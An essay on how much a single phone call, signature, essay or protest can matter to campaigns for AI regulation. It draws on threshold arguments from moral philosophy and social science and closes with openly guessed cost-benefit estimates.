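Campaigners seldom know how much pressure is enough. Suppose a senator's staff will tell her that voters care about AI audits once enough people have phoned, and that hearing this will make her five percentage points more likely to support audits. If "enough" is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 2,000, each of the first 2,000 calls has a one in 2,000 chance of producing the whole increase, or 0.0025 percentage points on average. In general, if the tipping point is equally likely to be anywhere among the first *M* contributions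 and reaching it brings a benefit *B*, each of those contributions is worth *B*/*M* on average. This is the same as an equal share of the benefit, even though only the contribution that reaches the tipping point has any effect.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, uses this reasoning to argue that people shouldn't buy factory-farmed chicken. A butcher might order another crate of 25 chickens only after he sells 25. Each customer then has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, which is as bad on average as causing one to suffer for certain. The customer doesn't need to know the crate's size, because a larger crate makes her less likely to trigger an order but makes the order proportionally larger.

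Kagan adds a correction that matters for campaigns. One purchase makes a difference only if the total lands exactly on a threshold, and the buyer's place in the queue is irrelevant. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. With 67 buyers, nobody could have prevented it alone, not even the fiftieth, because someone else would have taken her place. Kagan also accepts that a customer who somehow knew that 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could buy one without affecting the order.

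Mark Budolfson thinks people are often in nearly that position. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), he describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, each buyer has a one in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, so each sale should add one shirt on average. But anyone who knows the sales figures can see that sales will almost certainly not total exactly 18,001, so a sale adds practically nothing on average. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have reliable buffers of this kind, such as the meat that shops expect to have left over.

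His arithmetic is right, but the same reasoning can also show that a contribution is worth more than an equal share. Suppose a parliament debates any petition that reaches 100,000 signatures. If similar petitions reliably collect about 15,000, another signature is worth almost nothing. If the organisers expect about 100,000, give or take 10,000, one signature has about a one in 25,000 chance of deciding whether the debate happens, which is four times its equal share of one in 100,000. A person who wants to sign or donate where it counts therefore needs to know how close the campaign is likely to come to the threshold.

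In an article on Kagan's argument, Mösenbacher distinguishes thresholds that recur from thresholds that people can cross only once. A butcher reorders repeatedly, so a customer is never far from the next order. Congress may pass a law on AI audits once in a decade, and for most of that time one more phone call may still leave the total far below the threshold.

The noise from random sampling makes one person's effect unpredictable but, unlike a buffer, doesn't make it smaller on average. Suppose a senator relies on a poll of 1,000 people in a state with a million voters. If one voter changes her mind, the senator will usually not notice. But that voter has a one in 1,000 chance of being in the poll, and if she is, she moves the result by 0.1 percentage points. On average she moves it by 0.0001 points, which is exactly her share of the electorate. An office that throws away every form letter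 does have a buffer, and sending it another one achieves nothing.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross, who used the chicken argument before Kagan, maintains that its critics have not refuted it. Much of the dispute is about facts that differ from case to case. Someone who has sold T-shirts for years can predict next month's sales, but nobody has years of experience with how Congress responds to pressure over superintelligence. It is more reasonable to treat the tipping point as equally likely to be anywhere when an issue is new, and less reasonable as people learn how officials react.

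Julia Nefsky made a different objection in a 2011 reply to Kagan. His argument needs some contribution to tip the outcome, and she doubts that every collective problem works that way. Kagan tries to prove that they all must by imagining a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice. The victim says he is in no pain when every switch is off and in terrible pain when they are all on. His answer must change somewhere in between, so Kagan concludes that at least one switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Nefsky replies, roughly, that people can answer a vague question differently without feeling any different.

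Her doubt seems fair for slow changes in what officials take seriously. A thousand articles might together turn a minister's amusement about AI risk into concern, even if no single article did. Her doubt has less force for a vote in Congress, where a bill either passes or fails. In 2017 Nefsky suggested that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. That would give people a reason to join in, but no way to tell how strong the reason is or whether their time would do more good elsewhere.

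*Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) shows that more uncertainty about the tipping point increases contributions if people value the goal highly enough, and reduces them if they don't. Suppose that contributing costs $1. If the tipping point is equally likely to be any number of contributions from 91 to 110, one person has a one in 20 chance of being decisive, so contributing is worthwhile for anyone who values success at more than $20. If the range is 51 to 150, the chance is one in 100, and she has to value success at more than $100. People who value success at $200 will make 110 contributions when the range is narrow and 150 when it is wide, because they keep contributing until success is certain. People who value it at $50 will contribute when the range is narrow but not when it is wide. McBride's experiment supported his predictions only moderately, but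 his reasoning suggests that a campaign will keep more of the supporters who care less about the goal if it can tell them roughly how many contributions are enough.

### Chains of people

People often decide what to do by watching others. In a *threshold model*, each person acts once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. The first has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if no one else has. The second has a threshold of 1, the third has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person sets off the second, those two set off the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

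If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical. For the same reason, an open letter signed by only one employee of an AI company is poor evidence that the others are content.

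If the 100 people were employees deciding whether to sign such a letter, the person with a threshold of 1 would be responsible for 99 signatures. If the person with a threshold of 50 became slightly more cautious, the letter would stop at 50 signatures. If we work out how many signatures the letter would lose if each person in turn became slightly more cautious, the losses add up to about 5,000, though the letter has only 100 signatures. Dividing the credit equally would make no sense here, because each person would get credit for just one signature.

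Real chains may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who sometimes act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. They gave groups of 100 an average threshold of 25, with a moderate spread around it. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, only about a quarter of the chains reached nearly everybody. When people made occasional errors, almost all the chains did so within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted early and kept the chain going. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten rounds, but groups of ten stayed unpredictable.

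One person is therefore easier to replace in a large crowd than in a small team. If nine colleagues are waiting to see whether a tenth will object to a risky release, there may be nobody else to object first. But these results come from simulations that assume people can act by mistake and then change their minds. Employees are unlikely to resign publicly by mistake, so protests with serious personal consequences may be closer to Granovetter's rigid version.

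### What people say only in private

The economist Timur Kuran studied *preference falsification*, which means hiding one's real opinion in public for fear of the consequences. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people who hated their governments had praised them in public, so neither the governments nor their opponents knew how many would join a protest once it looked safe.

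Something similar may happen in the AI industry. In Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Kobi Leins report that many insiders told them privately of their unease but would not speak publicly, because they feared being silenced, sidelined or fired. They compare this with banking before the 2008 crash, when worried bankers sent anonymous emails to the *Financial Times*. They give no numbers, and people who confide in two specialists in AI ethics are probably more worried than their colleagues. Their essay also predates ChatGPT. The employee letter of July 2026 is weak evidence of how many insiders would oppose their bosses today, because several of the bosses signed it too.

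Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 engineers want it to slow down, but each will say so only if at least ten others do. Nobody speaks, and each of the 60 may conclude that hardly anyone agrees with her. If one engineer speaks up anyway, nothing changes, because the others are still waiting for ten. But she could collect names in confidence and promise to publish them only when she has eleven. Each of the eleven would then have ten companions, and once their names were public, the other 49 could join safely. One person's effect can therefore be zero or very large, depending on how she organises her contribution.

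Preference falsification can also hide doubts about the danger. An employee of a group that campaigns against superintelligence may come to think the risk is small but keep quiet because of her colleagues and her salary.

### How large a committed minority has to be

Campaigners sometimes claim that they need to convince only a quarter of the public. The figure comes from *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

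In the five groups where the confederates made up less than 25%, only about 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome. Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that campaigners who are just short of the threshold see little effect and may give up, because they have no way to know how close they are.

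Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold isn't universal. In their model it depends on how many past interactions people remember, and earlier researchers had proposed thresholds from 10% to 40%. The participants in their experiment also had no reason to care which name won, as long as everyone used the same one. People who disagree about AI care very much about the outcome, and a company with billions of dollars at stake won't change its position just to match the last person it dealt with. The other side can also have its own committed minority.

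Support from a quarter of the population means little by itself. Polls show that far more than a quarter of Americans already want AI companies to slow down, but Congress has passed no law to make them. The confederates in the experiment pressed their case in every encounter, which is much more than telling a pollster that one is worried. Bills also need a majority to pass, so a quarter of the House of Representatives, or 109 members, can't pass one without the support of many others.

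### People close to the decision

Influence over AI is very unequal. The figures below are invented, but similar ones may apply when a frontier company decides whether to postpone a model.

| Group | People | Share of the influence | Share per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | 20 | 80% | 4% |
| Other employees | 5,000 | 15% | 0.003% |
| Members of the public who speak up | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.000005% |

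An equal share would be about 0.0001%, twenty times what a member of the public has. But by the table's figures, a one in 10,000 chance of changing one executive's mind would give her 0.0004% on average, eighty times as much as being one voice in a million. She might change the executive's mind by finding a security flaw, or by giving a good argument to an employee the executive trusts.

Executives are also less free than the table implies. Investors, recruits and possible laws limit what they can do, and public anger affects all three. Some of the influence that the 20 people at the top seem to have therefore comes from the public.

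A person can also move closer to decisions by changing jobs, but she has to account for what the next-best candidate would have done in the role. Suppose a Senate aide can raise an AI bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, and the next-best candidate would have raised it by 0.8. By taking the job, she adds only 0.2 points. If the next-best candidate would have lowered the bill's chance by half a point, she adds 1.5. Replaceability reduces a person's impact most when the candidates are alike. It also affects people with rare skills, since the atomic bomb project continued without Rotblat.

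Some people have influence because they choose who gets heard. The Carnegie Council essay cites the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that big technology companies largely determine what AI research gets done, because they dominate both universities and the panels that advise governments. A committee aide who invites an independent engineer to a Senate hearing instead of another company executive may affect the hearing more than thousands of people who write in about it, though those people could use their letters to ask the aide to invite the engineer.

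### An estimate for one essay

Suppose a researcher is considering writing an essay in favour of a law requiring independent audits of frontier AI companies. All the figures in this estimate are guesses.

| Input | Guess |
|---|---|
| Chance that the essay influences someone involved in the decision | 1% |
| How far that changes the law's chance of passing | 0.1 percentage points |
| Value of the law | $10 billion, or about $30 per American |
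| Chance that someone else would have made the same case in time | 90% |
| Chance that any influence is harmful and not helpful | 20% |
| Cost | 40 hours at $50 an hour, or $2,000 |

A 1% chance of adding 0.1 percentage points to the prospects of a $10 billion law is worth $100,000. Since someone else would probably have made the same case, only a tenth of that, $10,000, is due to this essay. The essay could also backfire by persuading a legislator to support a badly drafted bill, making the cause look foolish, or interesting a reader in building the thing it warns about, as some early warnings about superintelligence did. If the essay does harm 20% of the time and the harm is as large as the help, those cases cancel out another 20% in which it helps. That leaves 60% of the $10,000, or $6,000. After subtracting the $2,000 cost, the essay is worth $4,000 to the world.

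The next table changes one guess at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Pessimistic guess | Net value | Optimistic guess | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of influencing someone | 0.1% | −$1,400 | 10% | $58,000 |
| Change in the law's chance | 0.01 points | −$1,400 | 1 point | $58,000 |
| Value of the law | $100 million | −$1,940 | $8 trillion | $4.8 million |
| Chance that someone else would have done it | 99% | −$1,400 | 50% | $28,000 |
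| Chance that influence is harmful | 60% | −$4,000 | 5% | $7,000 |
| Cost | $8,000 | −$2,000 | $500 | $5,500 |

Each pessimistic guess makes the result negative, so nobody should be confident that the essay is worth writing. But the value of the law affects the result by far the most, because people disagree about it so widely. Someone who expects auditors to find little might value the law at $100 million. Someone who thinks audits would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points would multiply that by eight billion people, which gives eight million lives, or $8 trillion at $1 million each. So two people can agree on everything about the essay's readers and still disagree about whether to write it, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

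The risk of backfire still matters when the stakes are high. If the law is worth $8 trillion but the essay's influence is harmful 60% of the time, the expected result is a loss of about $1.6 million. If harm is as likely as help, the essay's influence is worth nothing on average, however many people read it. The large figures also depend on small probabilities that nobody has measured. Parfit was right that people shouldn't ignore a small chance when a great deal depends on it, but guessing 1% when the true chance is 0.001% makes the answer a thousand times too high.

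Signing a letter costs much less, about $4 for five minutes of a person's time. Suppose a letter with 30,000 signatures raises the same law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 million if the law is worth $10 billion, and that 100 famous signatories account for nine tenths of the effect. Each famous signature is then worth $90,000, and each of the others about $33. With the same 20% chance of harm, these figures fall to $54,000 and $20. On these guesses, even an ordinary signature is worthwhile, though it wouldn't be if the letter had a tenth of the effect.

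The same figures give an estimate of how long people should spend checking the letter before signing it. A famous scientist who could tell whether the letter would do harm, and refused to sign if it would, would prevent an average loss of $18,000, which easily justifies several days of checking. An ordinary signatory who did the same would prevent a loss of about $7, which justifies eight minutes.
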